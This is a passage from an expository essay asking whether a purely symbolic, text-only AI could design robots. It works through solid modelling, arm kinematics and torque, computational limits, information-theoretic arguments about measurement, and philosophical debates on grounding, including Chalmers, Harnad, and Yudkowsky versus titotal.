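  union() {
    cube([40, 30, 3]);         // base plate
    cube([3, 30, 40]);         // upright plate
  }
  translate([25, 15, -1])
    cylinder(h = 5, d = 4.2);  // hole for a 4 mm bolt
}
```

Apart from the slight faceting of the circle, a point belongs to the bracket if it lies in either plate and does not satisfy

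$$(x-25)^2 + (y-15)^2 < 2.1^2$$

The point (10, 15, 2) is therefore in metal and (25, 15, 2) is in the hole. The program determines whether every point in space is in the solid, so it defines exactly one solid. The "less than" sign matters a little because subtracting the whole cylinder, including its surface, would leave the hole without a wall. Requicha used modified versions of addition and subtraction that put the surface back.

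The rest can be worked out by arithmetic. The bracket's volume is about 6,890 cubic millimetres, so in aluminium it weighs roughly 19 grams. Below the top of the upright, a hex key with an arm longer than 22 millimetres can't turn a full circle around the bolt. Without the program's first line, OpenSCAD's default settings would give a hole this small only seven flat sides, with the middle of each side 1.89 millimetres from the centre, so the bolt, which has a radius of 2 millimetres, wouldn't fit. Someone looking at the part would spot this problem at once, but the software's manual contains enough information to predict it.

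Factories already receive part designs in symbolic form. The usual exchange format for solid models, STEP, is a text file. Many milling machines take lines such as `G1 X40 Y15 F300`, which moves the cutter in a straight line to x = 40 and y = 15 at 300 millimetres a minute. People like to see a rendering before approving an order, but the machine doesn't use one. In *Modelling, Trajectory Calculation and Servoing of a Computer Controlled Arm*, Paul (1972) already used a symbolic data structure to model the objects around a robot arm at Stanford.

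Symbolic rules can also generate whole robot bodies. *PĀŅINI* (Debnath and Roy Choudhury, 2026) presents a grammar whose rules, such as AddLimb and Extend, translate directly into rotations and shifts in three dimensions. Applying AddLimb $n$ times puts leg $i$ at an angle of about $2\pi i/n$ around the torso, so a six-legged body gets a leg roughly every 60 degrees. Every body the grammar produced obeyed its structural rules, compared with between 0 and 82% of the designs from methods that edited without the grammar. In a test where very few designs were feasible, coordinating the limb placement kept 95% of the edited designs feasible, while 6,000 draws of unstructured numbers produced no feasible designs.

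A body that the grammar allows isn't necessarily a good one, though. Debnath and Roy Choudhury put 100 random eight-limbed bodies in a physics simulator with a fixed rhythmic control signal. In two seconds the best moved 88 centimetres forward and the worst 34 centimetres backward. Searching with the grammar also didn't find better bodies than strong general-purpose optimisers did. The grammar guaranteed that a description was of a robot, roughly as Requicha's conditions guarantee that a description is of a solid.

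### Reaching for a point

The bracket example involves no movement, whereas the "reach" argument from the AGI mailing list was that no symbolic process could practically turn one general word into the different movements needed for a light bulb and a shoelace.

Suppose the kitchen robot gets a small arm that moves in a vertical plane. The upper arm is $L_1 = 0.30$ metres long and the forearm is $L_2 = 0.25$. Let $\theta_1$ be the angle of the upper arm above the horizontal, and $\theta_2$ the angle by which the forearm bends away from the upper arm's line. With the shoulder at the origin, the tip is at

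$$x = L_1\cos\theta_1 + L_2\cos(\theta_1+\theta_2), \qquad y = L_1\sin\theta_1 + L_2\sin(\theta_1+\theta_2)$$

The task is to run this backwards and find the angles from the target. Squaring both equations and adding them removes $\theta_1$, because the distance from shoulder to tip depends only on how far the elbow bends:

$$\cos\theta_2 = \frac{x^2+y^2-L_1^2-L_2^2}{2L_1L_2}$$

For the target (0.40, 0.20), the right-hand side is (0.20 − 0.09 − 0.0625) / 0.15, or 0.317, so the elbow bends by 71.5 degrees. The shoulder angle is the direction of the target minus the angle that the bent forearm adds:

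$$\theta_1 = \operatorname{atan2}(y, x) - \operatorname{atan2}(L_2\sin\theta_2,\; L_1+L_2\cos\theta_2)$$

Here $\operatorname{atan2}(y, x)$ is the direction from the origin to the point $(x, y)$. The target lies at 26.6 degrees and the forearm adds 32.0 degrees to the shoulder angle, so the shoulder angle is −5.5 degrees, slightly below horizontal. Putting both angles back into the first pair of equations gives (0.40, 0.20) again.

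The same two lines handle every other target.

| Target (m) | Elbow | Shoulder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0.10, 0.50), high up | 44.2° | 58.7° |
| (0.40, 0.20), in front | 71.5° | −5.5° |
| (0.30, −0.35), near the floor | 66.4° | −79.2° |
| (0.50, 0.30), too far | none, since the cosine would be 1.25 | none |

Any point between 0.05 and 0.55 metres from the shoulder has a solution, if the joints can turn far enough. Most have two, because the elbow can bend either way. The other solution for (0.40, 0.20) is an elbow angle of −71.5 degrees and a shoulder angle of 58.6 degrees. In the first solution, the elbow is about 3 centimetres below the shoulder, so if the shoulder sits at table height, the elbow would have to go through the table. A program can detect this by computing the elbow's height.

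So one formula covers every "reach", although the coordinates of the target still have to come from somewhere.

The problem is harder for arms with more joints. The University of Illinois' *Inverse Kinematics*, a textbook chapter, explains that in general no closed formula exists, and that a target may have no solution, several or infinitely many. Even so, it says, many techniques solve the problem quickly and fairly reliably. Northwestern University's *Inverse Kinematics of Open Chains* describes the usual numerical approach, which is to start with a guess and improve it step by step. This works for any arm but finds only one solution. It can be fast. If the two-link arm starts with its upper arm horizontal and its elbow at a right angle, the tip is 112 millimetres from the target. Newton's method, which treats the arm's motion as if it were linear near the current posture, reduces that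 error to 21 millimetres in one step and to less than 1 in two.

Next, the arm has to be strong enough. The worst case for the shoulder is the arm stretched out horizontally with a load at the tip. Say the load is 0.5 kilograms, the links weigh 0.20 and 0.15 kilograms with their mass centred, and the elbow motor weighs 0.10. Each mass pulls down at its own distance from the shoulder:

$$\tau = 9.81 \times (0.20 \times 0.15 + 0.10 \times 0.30 + 0.15 \times 0.425 + 0.50 \times 0.55) \approx 3.9 \text{ N m}$$

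The load accounts for about 70% of that. At the target (0.40, 0.20) the shoulder needs only 3.1 newton-metres, because the load is closer to it. The elbow needs 1.4 newton-metres at full stretch, so the designer has to check that a 0.10-kilogram motor can supply it, since a heavier one would increase the torque needed at the shoulder. These figures are for holding the arm still. Starting to lift the outstretched arm with an angular acceleration of 5 radians per second squared takes another 1.0 newton-metre. The calculation leaves out friction and play in the gears, which have to be measured.

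### The cost of exact answers

One can accept all of this and still doubt that a program could do such calculations for a whole machine in reasonable time. The mathematical theory partly supports this doubt.

It starts well for the encoding view. In work published in 1948, the logician Alfred Tarski proved that elementary geometry is *decidable*, meaning that a mechanical procedure can settle every statement in it as true or false. The statements can use addition, multiplication, equality and inequality of real numbers, along with "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is". For example, suppose the chassis is 100 millimetres long inside, the motor takes up the first 30, and the battery is 65 millimetres long. Whether the battery fits is the question of whether this is true:

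$$\exists x\,(x \ge 30 \;\wedge\; x + 65 \le 100)$$

It is, with 5 millimetres to spare. Joint angles fit into this language if each angle is written as a pair of numbers $c$ and $s$ with $c^2 + s^2 = 1$. Whole numbers as such don't fit, so Tarski's result doesn't cover a question about every possible number of gear teeth, but a designer can try the sensible tooth counts one at a time. Any question the result does cover can be answered without looking at a diagram.

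Tarski's procedure was too slow to be practical. In 1975, George Collins found a much faster general method. It divides the space of all the variables into cells within which no formula in the statement changes sign, then tests one point in each cell. But the time it takes can still be *doubly exponential* in the number of variables. If $n$ variables gave exactly $2^{2^n}$ cells, 5 variables would give about 4 billion cells and 6 would give about 18 billion billion. The position and orientation of a single loose part take six variables to describe.

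Planning movements is itself hard. John Reif showed in 1979 that deciding whether a jointed body can get from one position to another among obstacles is *PSPACE-hard*. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as difficult as every problem in that class, and computer scientists generally believe that no fast method solves all cases of one. Reif's proof uses contrived obstacles, arranged so that the body's movements past them imitate the steps of a computer.

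Kitchens aren't like that. Reif's result also depends on letting the number of joints grow. For an arm with a fixed number of joints, later methods take time that grows only as a power of the number of obstacles, though the power can be large. A program can check every posture of the two-link arm in steps of 1 degree, for a total of 129,600. Seven joints would give nearly $10^{18}$ postures, so planners pick postures at random, discard those that collide with something, connect neighbours when the arm can move directly between them, and search the resulting network for a route.

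Sampling gives up certainty. If every route has to pass through a gap that contains 1% of all postures, 1,000 random samples miss the gap about once in 23,000 tries. If the gap contains 0.001%, they miss it 99% of the time. When a planner finds no route, one may still exist. Engineers accept this because ordinary tasks usually leave some room. *Fast Robot Arm Inverse Kinematics and Path Planning* (Arathorn, 2019), for example, describes a quick and fairly general way to compute both joint angles and paths for an arm surrounded by complicated obstacles. Shapes can be approximated too. If a program only has to detect whether two parts come within a tenth of a millimetre of each other, it can replace curved surfaces with small triangles and check those.

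These limits come from the problem itself rather than from a lack of senses, so a robot with excellent cameras faces them too, as does a person getting a sofa up a staircase. The person can push, feel the sofa catch on the banister and try another angle. That saves calculation, but it is still a search, and a contrived enough staircase would defeat it. Larkin and Simon's work on diagrams suggests that a good choice of data structure saves far more effort in practice than the worst-case theorems imply.

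### Words and numbers

The examples so far are symbolic, but they rely very little on words. This matters for an objection in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), which describes language as a shared codebook. People cannot compare their sensations directly, so they exchange entries from the codebook. The entries are indices, and a reader loses whatever it cannot look up in its own perception.

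That seems right about "crimson" and "snug", but much less right about "3.1 mm". A reader who has never touched a shaft can tell that 3.1 is more than 3.0 and by how much, and can add and rotate such quantities without looking anything up. The reader does not know how a tenth of a millimetre feels between the fingers, which a machinist would miss but a milling machine does not need.

Todor Arnaudov (2011) similarly argued in a blog post that embodiment is "not a mystery". In Arnaudov's view, a body mostly provides a fixed set of coordinate spaces, a way to act and see the coordinates change, and several kinds of input to relate to one another. In a letter to the AGI mailing list the same year, however, Arnaudov favoured systems with sensors and motors over learning from text, arguing that raw numbers in a coordinate system are more general than words. The letter traces the meaning of "house"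 through door, wood, material and surface to "wet", and ends with records of temperature and pressure at a fingertip. A thermometer and a pressure gauge could make those records, but only through physical contact with the water.

In *The Missing Root*, Magnan and Kozlowski (2026) argue that a model working only with words has no internal means of representing continuous shape, orientation or clearance. They don't think the remedy has to be images, so they gave Qwen3-1.7B, an existing language model, a small workspace that describes objects in numbers. The workspace increased the model's size by 4.4%. Each object gets five numbers for its position, rotation and size, and 32 more for its shape. The shape numbers come from a program trained to compute *signed distance*, which is how far a point is from the object's edge, negative inside and positive outside.

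The model reads a description in English, places the objects, moves them as instructed, and answers questions such as whether the triangle is now inside the cup. Before it answers, the software hides all the earlier text, so the model has to work from the numbers in the workspace. Magnan and Kozlowski trained it on 2,840 nouns that people had matched to about 50 simple outlines. It also produced suitable shapes for nouns left out of that training, including "croissant" and "umbrella".

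There are only a few outlines, all of them flat, and people who had seen croissants did the labelling, so human vision contributed something. But the workspace received no images, and numbers for position and shape were enough to answer the questions. The result is stronger evidence that adding a workspace helps than that ordinary language models have nothing like one inside.

### Thinking without senses

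An engineer can use the arm formula without deciding whether a program that computes it is thinking. Philosophers have asked whether anything without senses could think, and *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (Chalmers, 2024) argues that it could.

Chalmers argues against the thesis that thinking requires having had, at some time, the capacity to sense. To refute it, he only has to show that what he calls a *pure thinker* is possible, a being that thinks but has never had any senses or mental imagery. In the eleventh century, Avicenna imagined a man created floating in a void, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart, who would still be aware that he existed. Chalmers admits that this man isn't quite a pure thinker, since he has senses but isn't using them. His own first example is a machine that thinks about arithmetic and proves that there are infinitely many primes.

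Chalmers argues that a pure thinker is conceivable, at least on first appearances, and that whatever is conceivable in this way is possible unless something defeats the inference. He then considers views that might defeat it. One holds that *all* concepts are partly made of sensory experience. Others hold that all thought depends on connections to the environment, on the body or on action. He accepts a weaker version of each, which applies only to *some* thought. For example, it's plausible that the concept of red is partly sensory, but much less plausible that the concept of two is. Only the strong versions would rule out a pure thinker, and he finds the evidence for them poor.

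Chalmers thinks a pure thinker could not fully have the concept of red or loud, and arguably not of walking or dancing. It couldn't know how to ride a bicycle. He finds space a harder case. He suspects that part of the ordinary concept of space comes from perceiving it, and a pure thinker would lack that part, but it could still have "a structural or mathematical conception of space". If it could also read and write, it would be much more like a purely symbolic system, and it could learn from testimony and refer to particular things, such as Barack Obama or water.

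If that is right, the arm calculation uses only the part of the concept that a pure thinker could have, because the formula for the elbow angle doesn't include how a bent elbow looks or feels.

The argument is still fairly weak support. Chalmers calls his quick arguments far from conclusive. Even if they succeed, they show only that a mind of this kind is possible. They don't show that learning from text would produce one, let alone one that could design a gearbox.

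He also suggests that a powerful language model could do as well as an image-trained one if it received the same images written as text. A colour picture 1,000 pixels square would become 3 million numbers. He is tentatively inclined to count processing such text as a kind of sensing. This may not support the encoding view much, because the system's knowledge would then come from a camera, and the symbols would only transmit it.

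The main objection to Chalmers comes from Harnad, who argues in *Vector Grounding?* that neural networks don't escape the grounding problem by computing with vectors. The symbols of vector algebra still have arbitrary shapes, so the learner can still define symbols only in terms of other symbols. On this view, a mathematical conception of space is a set of formulas that could be about anything with the same structure, so it isn't a conception of space.

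That is true of the arm. Two alternating voltages of 0.30 and 0.25 volts, 71.5 degrees out of step, add up to 0.447 volts by the same equation that gives the distance from shoulder to tip. The mathematician Max Newman made a general version of this point against Bertrand Russell in 1928. He argued that if we know only that some things stand in relations with a certain structure, we know almost nothing about them, because any large enough collection of things has relations with that structure.

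*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets out three replies to worries of this kind. Piantadosi and Hill hold that the meaning of a concept lies largely in its relations to other concepts, as with "prime number" or "quark". Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that language models may inherit reference from the community whose words they learned, much as people refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having been there. Pavlick thinks thought experiments can't settle the matter and researchers should examine what the models represent. When researchers were last surveyed on the question, in 2022, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

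A more mechanical form of the reply about community suits the robot question best. When the system writes `X40`, the milling machine moves its cutter 40 millimetres, which makes the number refer to a length rather than a voltage. Davis says something similar about ordinary software, where a symbol means what the programmer intends it to mean, though he notes that this doesn't cover symbols a program invents for itself. Harnad could accept the point about the milling machine and still deny that the system understands anything, but the bracket would come out the same.

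### Where the numbers come from

A design can be expressible in symbols and still be wrong. A library containing every possible text file would include flawless plans for the kitchen robot, but it would include far more plans for robots that don't work. Requicha's conditions guarantee that a file describes one definite solid, but that solid could be a bracket with its hole in the wrong place.

Supporters of the encoding view also have to explain how a system would pick the right file, and they have shown much less about this. Davis argues that the knowledge must at least be learnable, because every concept a person has was learned at some point, by that person, by the culture or by an ancestor through evolution. That's a good reason to think a machine could learn about space from experience, but it doesn't show how much of that knowledge was ever written down. In 2015, Davis doubted that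 machine learning alone would produce flexible reasoning about something like a cheese grater, such as predicting that pulling the cheese upward will work on the small holes but not on the large ones. He was writing before large language models existed, and the question can now be tested experimentally.

The arm example has the same gap. Its 3.9 newton-metres came from masses and lengths given in the problem, but someone who asks for "a small arm that can lift a bottle of water" supplies none of them. The system might know from reading that half a litre of water weighs half a kilogram, and it might find the elbow motor's weight on a data sheet. If the motor that arrives weighs 0.15 kilograms instead of 0.10, the shoulder needs about 4.1 newton-metres, and the formula will give that answer once somebody weighs the motor.

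## What has to be measured

Suppose two workshops order the elbow motor from the same data sheet. One receives a motor that weighs 0.10 kilograms, and the other receives a newer version that weighs 0.15. A purely symbolic system has read everything written about this motor, all of it from before the change. It has the same text to work from in both cases, so it will reach the same conclusion about the weight and must be wrong in at least one workshop. More intelligence wouldn't help, because deduction can't distinguish between two situations that fit the same text.

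This is the core of the measurement view. Its supporters agree with the encoding view about what symbols can represent, and with the insufficiency view that a system gains little by rearranging the symbols it has. They think only a measurement is missing, and that it matters little who takes it. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023) gives a simpler example. If someone mentions having three siblings, the first male and the second female, no intelligence can work out the sex of the third from that statement, but a few family photos might settle it.

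### Where information comes from

Information theory has an exact version of this argument, called the *data-processing inequality*. In words, nothing that anyone computes from a set of data can contain more information about the data's source than the data already did. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, write it as

$$I(Y;W) \le I(X;W)$$

Here $W$ is the source, $X$ is the data collected from it, and $Y$ is anything produced from $X$ alone, with or without random guessing. $I(X;W)$ is the *mutual information*, the average number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $W$. For the robot, $W$ is the actual workshop, $X$ is everything the system has read, and $Y$ is the design it produces.

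If the motor is equally likely to weigh 0.10 or 0.15 kilograms, one bit of information is enough to determine its weight. Text that would be the same in both cases provides none of that information, and neither does any conclusion drawn from it. A data sheet that gives the right weight nine times out of ten provides about 0.53 bits. Using that sheet alone, the system can't get the weight right more than nine times out of ten. To do better, it needs new text, such as a message from someone who has weighed the motor.

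Despite the inequality, a reader can learn a huge amount about the world from a library, because people weighed, timed and broke things and wrote down what happened. The 19-gram estimate for the aluminium bracket depended on the density of aluminium, which a reader can look up only because somebody else measured it. But most of what a library contains is about kinds of things rather than individual objects, so a book from 2020 contains information about a motor built in 2026 only to the extent that the new motor resembles older ones.

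A text can also contain information that its reader can't use. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines a detailed encyclopaedia of the world written in Linear A, a Minoan script that nobody can read. Given a much shorter text in both Linear A and English, like the Rosetta Stone, an English speaker could translate the whole encyclopaedia, even though nothing in it had changed.

Armstrong then imagines a random text of the same length. Some key might turn that into an encyclopaedia too, but the key would have to contain practically all the facts itself. A short key works for the real encyclopaedia because its writer knew about the same world as its reader.

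Hard thinking can sometimes replace the key. Michael Ventris deciphered Linear B, a related script, in 1952 without any bilingual text, although he could test guesses against place names and Greek. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) formalizes this by counting only the information that a reader with limited computing ability can extract. By that measure, decrypting a message creates information, so the data-processing inequality fails. *Data Checklist* (2024) more cautiously describes the same effect as making existing information more usable without creating any.

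Finzi and colleagues think the classical theory misses something important. The program AlphaZero became superhuman at chess using only the rules and a learning procedure, both of which are short, so in classical terms it learned almost nothing. Finzi and colleagues trained language models on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. They used three rules of about equal length, and the models had to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps. With one rule, the models soon learned all there was to learn, and with another they made no progress. With the third, they kept improving with more training, because that rule produced complicated but partly predictable patterns.

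This supports the encoding view, because much of robot design resembles chess. Once someone supplies the masses and lengths, a program can discover a great deal that nobody told it. But nobody has a complete description of a particular cheap gearbox the way AlphaZero had the complete rules of chess. If one of the gears has a chipped tooth, the system couldn't discover that by playing games against itself, however many it played.

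### What the arm's equations leave out

The equations for the two-link arm gave exact joint angles and a shoulder torque of 3.9 newton-metres. They left out gearbox losses, friction, play in the joints and the stiffness of the plastic.

Suppose the shoulder motor drives the arm through a 100:1 gearbox. Without losses, the motor would need 0.039 newton-metres of torque to raise the outstretched arm slowly. If friction in the gearbox wastes 30% of the motor's work, the motor needs 0.056 newton-metres. The same friction makes it easier to hold the arm still, so a motor could pass a test of holding up a bottle and still be too weak to lift it.

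Play is the small movement a joint can make before its gear teeth engage. One degree of play at the shoulder doesn't sound like much, but at the arm's full reach of 0.55 metres it moves the tip by

$$0.55 \times \frac{\pi}{180} \approx 0.0096 \text{ m}$$

or 9.6 millimetres, while the motor stays perfectly still. Gravity usually holds the teeth against one side, so this error may not appear until the arm swings past vertical or bumps into something.

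The links also bend. The forearm can be modelled as a solid printed bar 25 centimetres long and 2 centimetres square, with half a kilogram at the end. The textbook formula for its sag is $FL^3/3EI$, where $F$ is the load, $L$ the length, $E$ the stiffness of the material and $I$ a number that depends on the bar's cross-section. The end sags 0.64 millimetres if $E$ is 3 gigapascals and 0.96 millimetres if $E$ is 2. The actual stiffness depends on the plastic, the direction of the printed layers and how well they stuck together.

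Friction between a tyre and a ramp is much easier to measure than any of these. Someone glues a strip of the tyre's rubber under a block, puts the block on the painted board and tilts the board until the block starts to slide. At that angle, the pull down the slope, $mg\sin\theta$, equals the greatest friction the surfaces can provide, $\mu mg\cos\theta$. The weight cancels, leaving

$$\mu = \tan\theta$$

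A block that starts to slide at 27 degrees has a friction coefficient of about 0.51. The kitchen robot needs roughly 0.25, so its tyres should grip. An error of two degrees either way would put the coefficient between 0.47 and 0.55, so the tyres should still grip. The person can report the angle by typing "27". There are 91 whole-number angles from flat to vertical, so the reply contains at most 6.5 bits.

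Engineers routinely take such measurements for real machines. *System Identification and acados-Based NMPC for Swing-Up Control* (2026) fitted twelve numbers, six of them for friction, to the recorded movements of a double pendulum, which has two links like the arm. The fit couldn't recover each link's mass, length, centre of mass and inertia separately, because the motion depends only on certain combinations of them. Knowing those combinations is enough to control the pendulum, so a robot builder can leave some physical properties undetermined.

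The choice of friction formula matters too. In *Extended Friction Models for the Physics Simulation of Servo Actuators* (2024), two real two-link arms traced circles, squares and waves, and the physics simulator MuJoCo then reproduced the movements. On each arm, the best of the more detailed friction formulas more than halved the simulator's error compared with the standard one. For one arm, though, the formula that best fitted the individual motors was not the most accurate once they were in the arm, probably because it had fitted quirks of the test data. So the assembled machine still needs testing, even when its parts have been measured well.

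A designer can avoid some measurements by leaving a margin. A shoulder motor that can supply 6 newton-metres is strong enough whether the elbow motor weighs 0.10 or 0.15 kilograms. Roboticists do something similar in software with *domain randomisation*. They train a controller in many simulated worlds that differ in friction, mass and other properties, hoping it will work in the real one. Leaving a margin is a good reply to the two-workshops argument, because a system that can't tell two worlds apart may still find a design that works in both.

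Margins have drawbacks, however. A stronger motor is usually heavier, and it doesn't reduce play in the gears. *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (2025) reports that measuring also worked better than domain randomisation on two commercial robots, the four-legged Unitree Go2 and the humanoid G1. The method picks movements that should reveal the most about the unknown numbers. A purely symbolic system could choose which measurements to request in the same way, so it would need fewer of them.

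### How a symbolic system could get the numbers

| Route | What it can supply | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handbooks and data sheets | Typical values for a kind of material or part | This particular part may differ |
| Simulators | The consequences of given numbers | Somebody has to supply the numbers first |
| Questions to people | Facts about this particular object | Vague or mistaken answers |
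| Instruments that report digits | Precise readings that are easy to repeat | Somebody has to set them up correctly |

Handbooks are cheap and often good enough. For a mass-produced machine, one careful set of measurements can serve for many copies. *Towards bridging the gap* (2025) describes fitting a simulator to three different legged robots by adjusting numbers such as motor inertia, damping, friction and delay. Each fit took 10 to 24 hours of computing. Two of the robots had a delay of 7.5 milliseconds, which would be hard to guess from a drawing. For one of the robots, ANYmal, the same numbers worked for different units, although wear or new firmware could leave small errors. If the manufacturer published these numbers, a text-only system could read them.

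A simulator can show whether it matters how slippery the kitchen ramp is, though it can't measure the friction. The system could simulate the climb with friction coefficients from 0.1 to 0.8 and find that the robot starts to succeed at around 0.25. It then doesn't need the exact coefficient and can just ask someone to tilt the board to 20 degrees. If the block slides, the coefficient is below about 0.36, and the system can look for better tyres.

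People can answer questions about the actual ramp, which no handbook covers. An AI agent in RoboBuilder, a robot-design project discussed later, asked people for measurements. The quality of the answers depends partly on how the system asks. "How much play is there in the shoulder?" might get the reply "a bit". The system will probably get a number if it asks someone to hold the motor still, push the tip of the arm gently each way, mark where it rests each time and measure the distance between the marks.

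A system that only asks people for measurements is still purely symbolic, but one connected to instruments is harder to classify. A system that can request readings from a scale over a cable arguably has a sense, though a very narrow one.

Someone who holds the insufficiency view can treat either case as a concession, since the helper or the scale now does what a body would do. Supporters of the encoding view can reply that the system receives the same characters either way and can draw the same conclusions from them. The measurement view emphasizes that the characters depend on the motor. If the helper made up a number instead of weighing the motor, the message would look just as good but be useless.

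The label seems less important than how little the helper has to provide. Tintner wanted an AGI to imagine movements, and Brooks wanted intelligence to grow out of sensing and acting. A friend with a kitchen scale provides far less than either of them wanted, but only if the friend just takes measurements and doesn't quietly correct the design.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Even if some data is necessary, a sufficiently intelligent system might need very little. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, explored this idea in *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and Einsteins are common. Stars begin to flicker, sending one bit a second. The flickering stops after about a month and a half, when people have received 4,194,304 bits, which form a grid. More grids arrive at ten-year intervals. From the grids, people work out much of the physics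 of the senders' universe and eventually outwit the senders.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used data very inefficiently. He says that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. He accepts that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with, and that each new bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. But he thinks that limit is far above anything people have achieved.

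One detail of the story supports the measurement view rather well. After years of work on the first grid, two theories remain. One treats the grid as a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other treats it as a cellular automaton. A decade of brilliant analysis doesn't settle which is right, but the first 128 bits of the second grid show that the leading automaton theories are wrong.

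In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal argues that the webcam claim is wrong or at least misleading. The physicist grants that a superintelligence could learn a lot from a few frames. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, marks near its centre shift more than marks near its edge, and some marks disappear on one side as others appear on the other. From this, the system could guess that the apple is a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame could suggest acceleration, but each frame after that adds less than the one before.

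Newton's law of gravity is much harder to find, because two falling apples appear to contradict it. Under the law, all masses attract, but the apples speed up together without visibly approaching each other. Two 0.1-kilogram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about $2.7 \times 10^{-12}$ newtons. In ten seconds, with nothing else acting on them, each would move just over a nanometre. titotal's figure is about ten times smaller, apparently because of an arithmetic slip, but a webcam couldn't detect either distance. A gentle breeze pushes an apple billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory, but he needed heavy lead balls, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

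Many other theories fit the same frames. The camera could be inside an accelerating spaceship, the ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or things might speed up whenever nothing stops them. Newton's explanation requires an object out of view that is 25 orders of magnitude more massive than the apple. The classic evidence for preferring Einstein's theory to Newton's came from the orbit of Mercury and from starlight bending near the sun, neither of which appears in a video of an apple.

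Yudkowsky also suggested that a picture of a bent blade of grass might be enough. titotal answers that the bend depends on the grass's density, its mass and the internal structure that keeps it upright, none of which the picture shows. titotal later reveals that the post's two example pictures are computer graphics. The software that made them included neither Newtonian gravity nor relativity, so anyone who "deduced" either from the pictures would have been wrong about what produced them.

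Several replies defend Yudkowsky. One commenter pointed out that relativity also predicts Newton's formula very closely, so evidence for the formula doesn't favour Newton. A mind fluent in the mathematics might find Einstein's theory the simpler of the two. titotal replied that someone programming a falling apple would use neither theory and just make it accelerate at a constant rate. The commenter thought this confused the easiest way to simulate something with the simplest account of how it works, which seems right. Another reply was that the fundamental laws might fit in less than a kilobyte, while an image contains megabytes. But most of those megabytes describe the lighting and the spots on the apple, and Yudkowsky's own rule about uncorrelated bits applies to them.

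The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky wrote only that relativity would be among the hypotheses under consideration, and perhaps not the leading one. titotal takes him to mean that the frames would make relativity reasonably likely. The weaker claim is plausible, but it is little evidence of what anyone could learn from the apple, since a mathematician might write down the same equations without seeing one.

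LessWrong users tried a small version of the alien puzzle in 2022. One of them posted a binary file containing 2,095 numbers and asked the others to find the program that had produced it, which they did in two days. The program started from three numbers and repeatedly applied a simple rule. This is evidence that clever people can recover a short rule from strange data, though the organiser thought the puzzle had been too easy. The file used a standard number format and recorded every step of the program, while data from a webcam or a workshop is never that complete.

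Armstrong proposed a test closer to the situation of a text-only system, in which a language model is given every physics paper up to 1904 to see whether it can produce relativity. He expected GPT-3 and its successors to fail. Astronomers had published the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit by 1904, so the model would have at least some of the relevant measurements. A failure would therefore be better evidence about its reasoning than the apple example is.

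The laws of physics aren't the bottleneck for a robot builder, because any library has them. With enough computing power, the builder could calculate the friction of the ramp from those laws, but only given the positions of all the atoms in the paint and the rubber. Measuring those positions would be harder than measuring the friction directly by tilting a board.

The same disagreement appears in current forecasts about AI. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that AI could invent a learning method that needs no more examples of a job than a person does. AI might do this inside a data centre, because learning methods transfer well between tasks even when trained networks don't. For example, the same method worked for both chess and Go. If this is right, a few months might be enough to collect the data for most jobs, but even this optimistic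 forecast includes collecting data from the real world.

### Combining reading with experience

Goertzel reached a similar compromise in *Post-Embodied AI* in 2004, arguing that a body was valuable but not strictly necessary for general intelligence. His main worry about doing without one was efficiency. A person who knows apples also knows roughly how their stems curve and how bitter they are at each stage of ripeness. Someone could write all this down in principle, but people rarely put such knowledge into words and would find it painful to try. Cyc had 14 definitions of "in", and Goertzel thought none of them quite captured what people know from seeing thousands of things inside other things.

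He distinguished *pure embodiment*, in which a system knows only what it learns through its body, from *impure embodiment*, in which it also has other sources of knowledge. He preferred the impure kind. He planned to give a system a real or simulated body, talk with it about what it sees and does, and feed it as much ready-made knowledge as possible, preferably in simple English.

For example, someone could tell the system that if Ben gives Izabela a ball, she then has it. The system still has to learn that Ben no longer has the ball, though he may still have a cold after giving her one. Because it starts with the general rule, the system only has to learn a correction from experience, which is much easier than discovering the whole pattern. The double pendulum's designers worked the same way, taking the form of the equations from mechanics and using measurements only to fill in twelve numbers.

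Goertzel admitted that the approach could fail if patterns learned from perception didn't match patterns learned from language. His system, Novamente, was only about half complete, so he couldn't yet show that they would match. His arguments are also about what makes learning fast, so a system without a body might still learn slowly, though he suspected that teaching by conversation alone would be "very, very painfully slow".

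He was also sceptical about learning common sense from the internet. He agreed that the knowledge was there, at least implicitly, but thought that extracting it would require a sophisticated understanding of language, which in turn requires common sense. Text-only models have since learned a good deal of both together by predicting text, so researchers can now test how much they learned about space.

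## What models trained on text, and people born blind, know about space

A text-only model is a good test of what symbols can teach about space, because its training data includes many descriptions of space but no images. A multimodal model is a weaker test, even when the questions are typed, because it may have learned about space from photographs.

### An Othello board recovered from moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A new disc flips any line of the opponent's discs that it traps against another disc of the player's own colour, and a move is legal only if it flips something. The record of a game lists only the squares played, such as D3, C5, F6. To work out which moves are legal next, a reader has to know the colour of every disc, which the record doesn't include.

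*Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a small network that learned to predict the next move from lists of Othello moves. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) emphasises that the network never received the rules or saw a board. Even so, almost all the moves it predicted were legal.

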